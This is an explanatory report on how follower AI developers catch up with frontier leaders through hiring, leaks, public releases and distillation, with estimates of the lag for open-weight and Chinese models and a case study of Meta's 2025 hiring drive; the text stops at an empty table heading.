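# How AI developers catch up with the frontier: hiring, leaks and public releases

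## What passes between AI developers, and by which routes

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. A developer whose models are at the frontier is a leader, and one whose models are behind it is a follower, though the same company can lead in one skill, such as writing software, and follow in another. The lag is the time between the leader first reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Followers do a good deal of their own research, but they also learn from leaders by hiring their staff, picking up leaked information, and studying or training on what they release. What a follower can learn through each of these routes, or channels, depends on what there is to copy, which changes as work on a model progresses.

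### How a developer makes a frontier model

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Building a model starts with data and compute, the processing power used to train, test and run it. The developer gathers text, computer code and images, removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of each kind to use. A frontier training run uses many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Before committing those chips, researchers train many small models to find out which design and data mix give the best results for the money. These experiments help shape the training method, which includes the design, the data mix, the settings and the software that divides the work among the chips. Developers publish some of this method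 in papers. The unpublished parts that make training cheaper or models better are called algorithmic secrets.

Then the model goes through its first training. It predicts the next fragment of a text, and the software compares the prediction with the real fragment and slightly adjusts the weights. This happens trillions of times. The software saves the weights at intervals, so a thief could take a copy early on, but it would be worth little until late in the run. Chips sometimes fail, or the error rate suddenly jumps, and engineers learn to tell a passing fault from one that will ruin the run. This kind of know-how, which people carry with them and find hard to write down, is called tacit knowledge. It builds up at every stage, and much of it is about which experiments failed and why.

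After its initial training, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Developers train it on good examples and also have it attempt problems repeatedly, reinforcing whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Many models now write an intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Once a model has been post-trained, its worked solutions and well-written code are good training material for other models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

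The developer then tests the model, and its employees are the first to learn that a certain thing can be done. Outsiders may not find out for months. The developer may keep the finished model for internal use, limit access to selected customers (a gated release), or open it to all customers through an API, the interface through which their software sends requests and receives answers. With an API, the weights stay on machines that the developer or a licensed host controls. The developer may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

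### Five things worth copying

A follower might want five things from a leader. The first is the knowledge that something can be done. This includes no instructions, but it shows a research manager that a line of work could succeed, which can be enough to move a large budget. A method describes roughly how to do it, and tacit knowledge lets the follower make the method work on real machines. Outputs let a follower train a model towards a behaviour without knowing how the leader produced it. The weights are the finished model, which a follower can run and adapt without understanding the method, but having only the weights does not teach the follower how to build the next model.

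| | Hiring | Leaks | Public releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that it can be done | Yes, often before any announcement | Yes; a credible rumour is enough | Yes, and outsiders can check it |
| Method | Yes, within the limits of memory and law | Usually in fragments, unless documents get out | Only what the developer publishes or tests reveal |
| Tacit knowledge | Yes; the main route for it | Very little | Very little |
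| Outputs usable as training data | No | Only if files get out | Yes, though the developer may hide the reasoning trace |
| Weights | No | Only through theft or a breach of trust | Only if the model is open-weight |

Leaks, in this report, range from gossip to theft. An engineer who takes a drive full of code to a new employer counts as both a hire and a leak, and courts spend much of their time separating the two. None of the routes supplies compute, so a follower without chips can know everything in the table's first three rows and still have no model.

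### The same question in older industries

Economists were asking how firms learn a rival's technology long before language models existed. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) gave the broadest early answer in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, a survey of American manufacturing. They collected questionnaires from 650 research executives in 130 lines of business, a response rate of 41.6 per cent. They asked the executives to describe what was typical of their industry rather than their own firm, partly so that nobody would feel they were revealing company practice.

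The survey asked the executives to rate ways of learning about a competitor's new products and processes from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For products, independent research had the highest average score, 5.00, followed by reverse engineering (taking the rival's product apart) at 4.83 and licensing at 4.62. Hiring the innovator's research staff scored 4.08, about the same as publications and technical meetings (4.07) and patent documents (4.01). Conversations with the innovator's employees scored lowest, at 3.64. For production processes, which a customer never sees, reverse engineering fell to 4.07, and no other score changed by more than a quarter of a point.

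The best way for a firm to learn what a rival has done is to do research itself, because a firm working on the same problem can make sense of scraps of information that would mean nothing to an outsider. One executive told Levin and colleagues that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's research in areas where it was not imitating anyone.

The middling average for hiring is a bit misleading because ratings varied widely between industries. Even without the top and bottom fifth of industries, ratings for hiring as a way to learn processes ran from 2.7 to 5.0, a wider spread than for any other method. The researchers also sorted the industries into groups. In one group of 43 industries, hiring was the best-rated way to learn about processes, at 5.1, while in the largest group, of 68, it scored 3.7. The survey doesn't show which kind of industry AI resembles.

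In 89 of 129 industries, the executives also typically estimated that copying a major new product without a patent would take one to three years. They usually put the cost at more than half of what the innovator had spent on research. For an ordinary unpatented product, their most common estimate was six months to a year. In most industries, they thought that at most ten firms could duplicate a major innovation, and the usual estimate was three to five.

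These are opinions on a scale with no fixed anchor. In a comment printed with the study, the economist Zvi Griliches doubted that executives all used the scale the same way, since one's five might be another's four or six. Richard Levin replied that the questions on learning separated industries better than some of the other questions did. A bigger problem for the comparison with AI is that the sample left out firms without publicly traded securities, so it includes few start-ups.

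In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how soon rivals learn about new products and processes. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop one within about 12 to 18 months, and the details of its nature and operation leaked out within about a year. Levin and colleagues add that in nine of the ten industries Mansfield surveyed, the median respondent said rivals understood a new product within six to twelve months. Executives in Levin and colleagues' own survey gave a longer time, one to three years, for duplicating a major innovation, since rivals have to understand a product before they can build it.

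An earlier study by the same economist measured the cost of imitation. Mansfield and his co-workers gathered figures on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the rest. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost on average about 65 per cent as much as the innovation and took about 70 per cent of the time. For about one product in seven, however, the imitator saved no money, often because the innovator had tacit knowledge from long experience with related products that no patent disclosed.

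Both economists treat the outflow mostly as something that happens to the innovator, but Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, found that a lot of it is deliberate. He surveyed 294 technical middle managers in the American specialty steel and mini-mill industry. In the year before the survey, 85 per cent had received a request for specific technical information from someone at another firm, and 83 per cent had given some. They expected a favour in return, and the pattern of their decisions fitted their employers' interests, since a firm loses little by sharing information that a rival could easily find elsewhere or that has no bearing on what the two firms compete over. Steel was advancing in small steps at the time, though, so the survey is weak evidence about whether engineers would trade a discovery that put their company a year ahead.

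These findings apply only partly to AI. Executives in the 1987 survey rated secrecy as better protection for processes (4.31) than for products (3.57), and the explanation given was that firms want to show off new products and get them to customers. An AI company that sells access through an API shows customers the model's behaviour but keeps the model on its own servers, so reverse engineering is harder than it was with a pump or a radio. But every answer a customer receives is potential training material. Steel bought from a rival could not be used to improve a furnace in this way. Model weights also have no real counterpart in the older studies, because someone who stole a chemical firm's blueprint still had to build a plant.

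### How GPT-3 spread

GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, was the first large language model whose spread people could follow in detail. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, far more than most laboratories could then afford. OpenAI offered access through an API but did not release the weights. The paper gave the model's size, its design and an outline of its data, which developers of leading closed models now mostly withhold.

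Other developers could produce a model like GPT-3 in two ways. Replication means trying to rebuild a known model with a similar design and performance. Incremental research means changing something, such as the data, size or training recipe, to pursue one's own goals, and matching or exceeding the known model as a result. For two years nearly all developers took the incremental route, including DeepMind in London with Gopher, AI21 Labs in Israel with Jurassic-1-Jumbo, Naver in South Korea with HyperCLOVA and Baidu in China with ERNIE 3.0 Titan. A faithful replica with comparable performance came only in May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, so they could use a model like GPT-3 without building one.

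Compute was probably the biggest obstacle to replication. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to reproduce GPT-3, but the chips a Google programme lent it were not enough. CoreWeave, a cloud company, then supplied free compute, which EleutherAI used to train GPT-NeoX-20B, a respectable model that fell short of GPT-3. BigScience, a large research collaboration, trained its model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer through a compute grant worth about €3 million. The next obstacle was a lack of engineering experience, which public releases helped to overcome. NVIDIA had published Megatron-LM, software for training a language model across many chips, and Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on it.

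Meta had chips and engineers, and its project took about 78 days, including 33 for the training run. Two years had passed since GPT-3, so the work of copying cannot explain most of the delay. For a well-equipped company, at least part of the delay was the time it took to decide that a copy was worth having.

That makes the knowledge that something can be done, the least substantial of the five things, seem more important than one might guess. The GPT-3 paper showed that a much bigger version of a familiar design could do tasks nobody had trained it for. But public excitement rose sharply only when people with API access began posting demonstrations on Twitter. It is hard to say how much this influenced other laboratories. DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, and according to Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, GPT-3 gave that work an added organisational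 push.

### Catching up and overtaking

Meta's OPT-175B matched GPT-3 two years after GPT-3 came out. By then, DeepMind's incremental work had already produced Chinchilla, which outperformed GPT-3 with fewer than half as many weights because it was trained on several times as much text. Copying GPT-3 would not have revealed that a smaller model trained on more text could perform better, because GPT-3's makers had not discovered this.

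A little arithmetic shows why copying alone leaves a follower behind. Suppose a leader brings out a new generation of model every T months, and a follower needs a fraction r of that time to imitate each one, starting on release day. If early information lets the follower start e months sooner, the lag settles at

lag = rT − e

as long as r is no greater than 1. With a new generation every twelve months and the average ratio of 0.70 from the 48 industrial products, the follower stays 8.4 months behind for good. Three months' warning from a leak or a new recruit brings that down to 5.4. If r is above 1, as it was for some of the 48 products, a follower that works through the generations one by one falls further behind with each of them. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured r for frontier models in the way economists measured it for drugs and machinery.

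In this picture, better channels can shorten the lag but cannot put the follower ahead, because they carry only what the leader already has. But a follower that imitates in 0.70 of the time the leader took saves 3.6 months in every twelve, along with any money. If it uses that time and money for its own research, it may find something the leader has missed.

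## How far behind the followers are

On a chart with dates along the bottom and capability up the side, the lag is the horizontal distance between a leader and a follower. The vertical distance is the gap in capability between their best models on the same day, and it can grow while the lag stays the same.

A chart like this needs a single number for capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, scores 155.28 in the May 2026 edition, higher than any earlier model. If a follower releases a model on 23 June with the same score, its lag is 138 days, or about four and a half months.

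Small differences in score can change the estimated lag a lot. A follower at 154.1, about a point lower, would match OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, and its lag would be 194 days. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so the visible frontier rises in steps. A one-point difference can put the follower on a different step, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 152.4 to 163.1, covers several steps.

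Release dates can also mislead, because a company may have had the finished model for months. If the leader held its model back for L months and the follower held its own for F months, then

lag between finished models = lag between releases + L − F

If the leader's delay before release (L) is three months and the follower's is one, the lag of four and a half months in the example becomes six and a half. If the delays are swapped, it becomes two and a half. L can be large, as with o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024. OpenAI released the version that Epoch AI scored on 16 April 2025. If the December model was already as good as the April one, counting from the announcement adds almost four months to the lag of every model that later matched o3.

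Outsiders rarely know L or F, so they measure the public frontier and sometimes add a correction. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds a personal estimate of two months to the American lead over China, on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

### Current estimates

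On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January, and by 8 ECI points. For each day up to 28 May, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best model at the time was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. They resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated every score, and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

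That rule favors the follower. When the researchers required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Six months also fits better with the 8-point gap in skill, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement. Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

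Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but people often quote a figure for open-weight models as if it applied to Chinese models, or the reverse, although the two groups are different. Epoch AI compared countries and found that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The newest figures, dated 3 December 2026, come from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that places old and new models on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175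 days behind on 1 December. Earlier launches ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, with Kimi K3 at 95, so these launches show no steady trend.

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 because 29 days had passed. A follower's lag grows by one day each day until it releases a better model, then drops. If it releases a better model every P days, its average lag is its lag at launch plus P/2. This is one reason Epoch AI's figures, which average over every day, are longer than some of the launch-day figures.

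Defenders can use the lag in cyber skills to estimate roughly how long they have before anyone can download a model as good at attacking as today's closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models from January to September 2025. The safety research firm Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

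In October, Barry of Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months before. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it with a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had announced five months earlier. They say both models are strong at building complete cyber attacks unaided, which is a looser claim than equal scores. Anthropic also competes with Zhipu.

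The longest recent figure, nine months, is a projection. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, starts with an estimate of three to six months from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It argues that the gap could reach nine months if tighter rules on renting American chips and new defences against distillation hold Chinese developers back. In September, a Tom's Hardware headline had given Mozilla's estimate as four months (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). The November article also describes Epoch AI's result for GLM-5.3 as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" behind Claude Opus 5.5, though Epoch AI had measured only cyber skills. The projection may still prove right, and Raschka's December figures don't refute it, since limits on chips take time to affect finished models.

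### How often the lead changes

The leaders also overtake one another. The top position on the ECI passed to a different company six times between July 2025 and March 2026, according to the scores and release dates Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Date | New leader | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | 147.43 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.00 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 |
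| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 |

Each time another company passed OpenAI, OpenAI retook the lead within a month. Nobody builds a frontier model in two or three weeks, so OpenAI must already have been working on its next model. The short gaps between leaders reflect parallel work and launch timing, and they are weak evidence of how fast one company can copy another.

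The order is unreliable because four of the six changes depended on differences of about a point or less, well within the uncertainty of the scores. Anthropic does not appear in the table, although by December 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on the index that Raschka used.

### Why the measures disagree

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and concluded that it probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. This finding is compatible with AISI's estimate of four to seven months, though it sounds harsher, because CAISI was describing the vertical gap (the difference in capability) while AISI was describing the horizontal gap (the delay in time).

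General tests show the same contrast. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated from June data that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with 51 points on Artificial Analysis's main index. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had 60. A buyer can use the 3.4-month lag to judge how old a closed model GLM-5.2 can replace, but estimating when a follower will reach 60 requires a forecast of the follower's progress. The wait could be much longer than 3.4 months if the leader has just made a big jump.

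The measured gap also depends on the test. AISI's four-month gap came from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. AISI also used simulated networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model may stall either from lacking a particular cyber skill or from losing track of a long plan.

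Still, the pattern is what one would expect if followers learn separate skills before they can combine them. Other tests also suggest that the lag varies by skill. The Decoder reports that a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 set a record for open-weight models on offensive cyber tasks but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

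Benchmarks probably understate the general lag. Developers can see public tests and tune their models to them. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their makers tune more aggressively. The index also leaves out models that leaders have not released. AISI's tests have a smaller bias towards overstating the lag, because its researchers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

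Comparisons over several years have another weakness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark is useful mainly for comparing models from the period in which it was written. Once every strong model scores near the top of an old test, the test can no longer separate them. On a test written for today's leaders, models from 2023 all score near the bottom, and their order is mostly noise. A narrowing gap on one fixed set of tests may just mean that the leaders' scores have little room left to rise.

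Judging by public releases, the best open-weight models seem to have been roughly two to seven months behind the frontier in 2026. The upper half of that range is more plausible for difficult, many-step work.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Most followers have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, April 2026), Anson Ho asks whether a follower can make up the difference by using its compute more efficiently. It could invent better methods faster than the leaders, replicate theirs, or use their models to improve its own. Ho judges each option by whether it helps the follower more than the leader, since a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both gain equally.

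Ho expects leaders to invent faster than followers, if anything. Scarcity pushes developers to be efficient, and DeepSeek has produced several well-known efficiency methods, but testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Some inventions also help more in larger training runs, which favours developers that can afford them. Ho puts early-career researchers' salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for prices. He also points out that modern language models, the laws describing how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

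Replication has a better record. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months. Even so, a follower that understood every new method on release day would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Leaders also copy from followers, especially from those that publish their weights. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy the leaders' methods.

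Ho thinks the third approach, mainly distillation, helps most, perhaps reducing the compute needed severalfold. He concludes that followers can narrow a tenfold gap but probably not close it, though he says his evidence is limited.

The measured lags allow a rough check. Suppose the leader always has k times the follower's compute, and both multiply their effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better methods) by g every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its growth has made up the factor k, so

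lag in months = 12 × log k ÷ log g

ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that leading US developers have about 16 times the compute of Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. These figures imply that g is about 13. With that value, a tenfold compute gap would produce a lag of about 11 months.

Actual lags are mostly shorter. At g = 13, a lag of seven months means a remaining gap of about 4.5 times, and a lag of four months means about 2.4 times. A follower with a tenth of the compute is therefore making up a factor of roughly two to four by other means. This supports Ho's conclusion that the gap narrows but a good part of it remains. If the true lag is nine months, because of tuning and held-back models, that factor falls to about 1.5.

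IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which in this formula is a fourfold saving. This is consistent with Ho's "several times", but the two estimates are not fully independent because both draw on DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models. ChinaTalk's author suspects the full benefit of following is slightly larger, since a follower can also buy training material cheaply once it is no longer new.

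Individual models follow the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Raschka's method puts R1 130 days behind at launch. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute and came within two ECI points of it less than six months after its release. Neither case shows which of Ho's three approaches helped the developer catch up.

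The check also assumes the compute ratio stays fixed. American companies are building much larger data centres while export controls limit Chinese access to chips. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap with the US may be widening. Even at a constant ratio, a leader that can run more copies of a better model to speed up its own research could widen its lead. But a big new method could help the followers, as reasoning did.

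### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Some catching up requires no copying from the leader. As methods, data and software improve across the field, reaching a given level takes less compute, so followers can eventually reach levels that only a leader had the compute to reach before. DeepSeek's models, for example, improved while their training compute stayed almost constant. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, the first version of DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scores 133, while DeepSeek-V3.2, from a year later, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ and scores 146.

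This is hard to turn into a yearly rate, because the result depends heavily on which models are compared. DeepSeek-V3 scored above the original GPT-4 about 21 months after it, with less than a sixth of the compute. That implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of almost three a year, which is a minimum because DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model. But a version of DeepSeek-R1 matched the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, three months later with an eighth of the estimated compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 4,000 a year.

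The second rate is absurd because, even at its release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score could have been reached with less training compute. A sound estimate would compare the models that reached each score with the least training compute on each date, but developers of leading closed models seldom disclose how much they used. It would also have to separate general progress from the compute a follower saves by copying, which can't be done from a model's score and training compute alone.

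The difference affects how long a leader's advantage lasts. If the cost of a fixed capability fell threefold a year and nothing else helped, a follower whose budget stayed at a tenth of what the leader had spent on a model would need about 25 months to match it. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the follower would need 12 months. Followers have been much quicker because their budgets also grow and they learn from the leaders. But even if leaders kept their methods perfectly secret, falling costs would limit how long they could keep a capability to themselves. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

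## Hiring experienced staff

A follower that doesn't want to wait for costs to fall can hire people who have already built the kind of model it wants. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading developers as tightly connected rivals that hire from the same small pool of researchers, invest in one another and rent from the same cloud companies. In 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic.

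### What a new recruit brings

An engineer who has spent two years on post-training at a leading developer can tell her colleagues at a new company, within days of arriving, which broad approach the leader chose, the order of its training stages and roughly how much compute each stage gets. Much of this is brief enough to write on a whiteboard. Her old employer could also claim it as a trade secret more easily than anything else she knows.

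An experienced recruit also remembers which experiments failed at her previous employer. Suppose ten changes to a training method look promising, only one works, and each takes two weeks to test. A team that tests them in random order finds the one that works after 5.5 tests on average, or 11 weeks. If the recruit knows that five of the ten failed, the team has only five left and needs three tests on average, or six weeks. She has saved the team five weeks without revealing what worked. American trade-secret law can cover negative results, but it would be very hard to prove that a rival skipped an experiment because of something a recruit remembered.

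A recruit's judgement takes longer to show its value. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and researchers who have seen many improvements disappear at scale get better at guessing which ones will also work in larger models. This knowledge is tacit, so the developer catching up loses most of the benefit if the recruit leaves.

In the first section's formula, lag = rT − e, e is the head start and r is the share of the leader's time that the follower needs for each generation of models. News from inside the leader increases e, but the follower needs fresh news for each generation. Judgement lowers r. With a new generation every twelve months, cutting r from 0.70 to 0.60 shortens the lag by 1.2 months, and the lag stays shorter as long as the know-how stays current.

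Recruits also bring in their friends. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai worked together at Google DeepMind in Zurich, then moved together to OpenAI in late 2024 and to Meta in June 2025. Such a team already knows how to divide up the work, and its members together know more of the old employer's method than any one of them does. The first recruit also knows which former colleagues are good and which are unhappy, and an outside recruiter would struggle to find this out.

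### What stays behind

A recruit who obeys the law brings no code, data or compute from her former employer. She may know exactly how a piece of training software works and still need months to rebuild it, especially if her new employer uses different chips. Google trains its models on chips it designed, using its own software, so a method developed there often has to be reworked before it runs well on NVIDIA chips.

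An experienced hire usually knows only part of the method. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and someone who designed its post-training may know little about how another team filtered the data. Leading developers can also deliberately limit what each employee learns. OpenAI reportedly limited discussion of o1 during its development to employees cleared for the project. A follower can hire from several teams, but it then has to combine knowledge from different times and possibly different companies.

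What she does know goes out of date. If knowledge loses half its value every h months, and the follower can't use it until d months after the recruit last saw the inside of the leader, then

share of the value left = 2^(−d/h)

Nobody has measured the half-life h for frontier AI. Six months seems a reasonable guess for the details of a current training recipe, since open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by about that much in 2026. A recruit who starts three months after leaving would then bring 71 per cent of the original value, and one who waits a year would bring 25 per cent. Judgement about experiments probably lasts longer. If its value halves every three years, 79 per cent remains after a one-year wait. On these illustrative figures, a delay of a few months greatly reduces the value of some kinds of knowledge and hardly affects others.

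### Research on learning by hiring

The executives surveyed by Levin and colleagues gave hiring a middling average score, with wide differences between industries. Later researchers looked for the conditions that make hiring work. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied semiconductor engineers who had moved from American companies to companies based elsewhere. They identified the moves from patents and used patent citations to check whether knowledge moved with the engineers.

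A transfer was more likely if the hiring company depended less on its own earlier research, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and if the engineer worked outside the company's core technical areas. Companies with an established way of doing something seem to ignore newcomers who do it differently. This suggests that recruits are more useful to an AI developer when they start a new line of work than when they join a large team that already has its own method. But patents are a poor record of tacit knowledge, and AI developers keep many of their best methods out of them.

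Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) studied AI workers directly in *AI Spillover is Different*. They used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to map moves between over 16,000 American companies. They then estimated how much a company's output depended on the AI investments of the companies it hired from, after allowing for inputs such as capital and labour. After adjusting for the number of workers, they found that the gains from hiring AI workers were two to three times as large as those from hiring other information-technology staff.

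Companies benefited when they hired from employers with few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments, but gained little from hiring elsewhere. Wang and colleagues think that flat, experimental companies produce generalists who have seen both how a model is built and how it behaves in use. If that carries over to frontier developers, an engineer from a leader that gives each team a narrow task would help a new employer less than the leader's results suggest.

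This finding may not apply to frontier developers, because most AI workers in the records never worked on a frontier model and the data end in 2023. Companies that were about to do well may also have found it easier to attract good people. The researchers tried to account for this by using outside influences on hiring, such as differences in how states enforce non-compete agreements.

### Companies founded by leavers

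A group that leaves to start a company brings know-how but has no old habits to overcome. Anthropic is the most successful example. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former head of research, founded it in early 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, some of whom were main authors on the GPT-3 paper. The company released its first Claude model in March 2023 and, a year later, Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 in Anthropic's own tests. People who had helped build the leading model of 2020 needed about three years to reach the frontier again.

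xAI took less time. Elon Musk announced it on 12 July 2023 with a founding team drawn largely from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and its Grok 4 reached the top of Epoch AI's index two years later. In between, xAI had built one of the largest clusters of AI chips in the world, so its two years measure Musk's money as well as his staff. By February 2026 half of the twelve founders had left.

Mistral is an example of what experienced staff can do with a smaller budget. Arthur Mensch of DeepMind founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix of Meta. Mensch had worked on Chinchilla, and the other two had worked on Meta's first Llama models. In September 2023 Mistral released a model with seven billion weights that, in Mistral's own tests, beat a Meta model almost twice the size. The main idea, training a smaller model on more text, was already public, so the founders'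 advantage was mostly that they had used it before. Mistral has stayed in business and makes good models, but it has never led the frontier and has had far less compute than the companies that do.

These companies are famous because they survived. Adept, Inflection and Character.AI also had founders from leading laboratories, but much of their staff moved to larger companies in 2024.

### Meta's hiring drive

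Meta's 2025 hiring campaign is the fullest test so far of catching up by hiring, because the company started it after a public failure. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed users and scored far below the leading models. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. On 30 June, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named eleven recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, and others from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, an area where Meta was weak. By August, the company had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers.

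The size of these offers is uncertain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but he had an interest in making the recruits look greedy, and Beyer denied that his group had received such bonuses. Wang and colleagues cite press reports of packages between $200 million and $500 million for leading researchers. Offers this large are usually spread over several years and paid mostly in shares, and they often depend on staying or on performance, so a recruit can end up receiving much less than the headline amount.

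Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, came out on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after the announcement. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that it scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The two Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13 a year earlier. Meta says it spent the nine months rebuilding its software and methods for the first stage of training, including the model's design and the choice of data. Muse Spark was weaker at long, practical tasks, scoring 1,427 on a test of office work, against 1,676 for GPT-5.4 and 1,648 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

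Meta then released new versions quickly. In July Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less*. Artificial Analysis had changed the index since April, and the April model would have scored 43 on the new one, so the gain was eight points in three months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis on the September version, whose best form was available only to Meta's partners. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* gives the October score of a new family of models.

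| Release in 2026 | Model | Score | Position at release |
|---|---|---|---|
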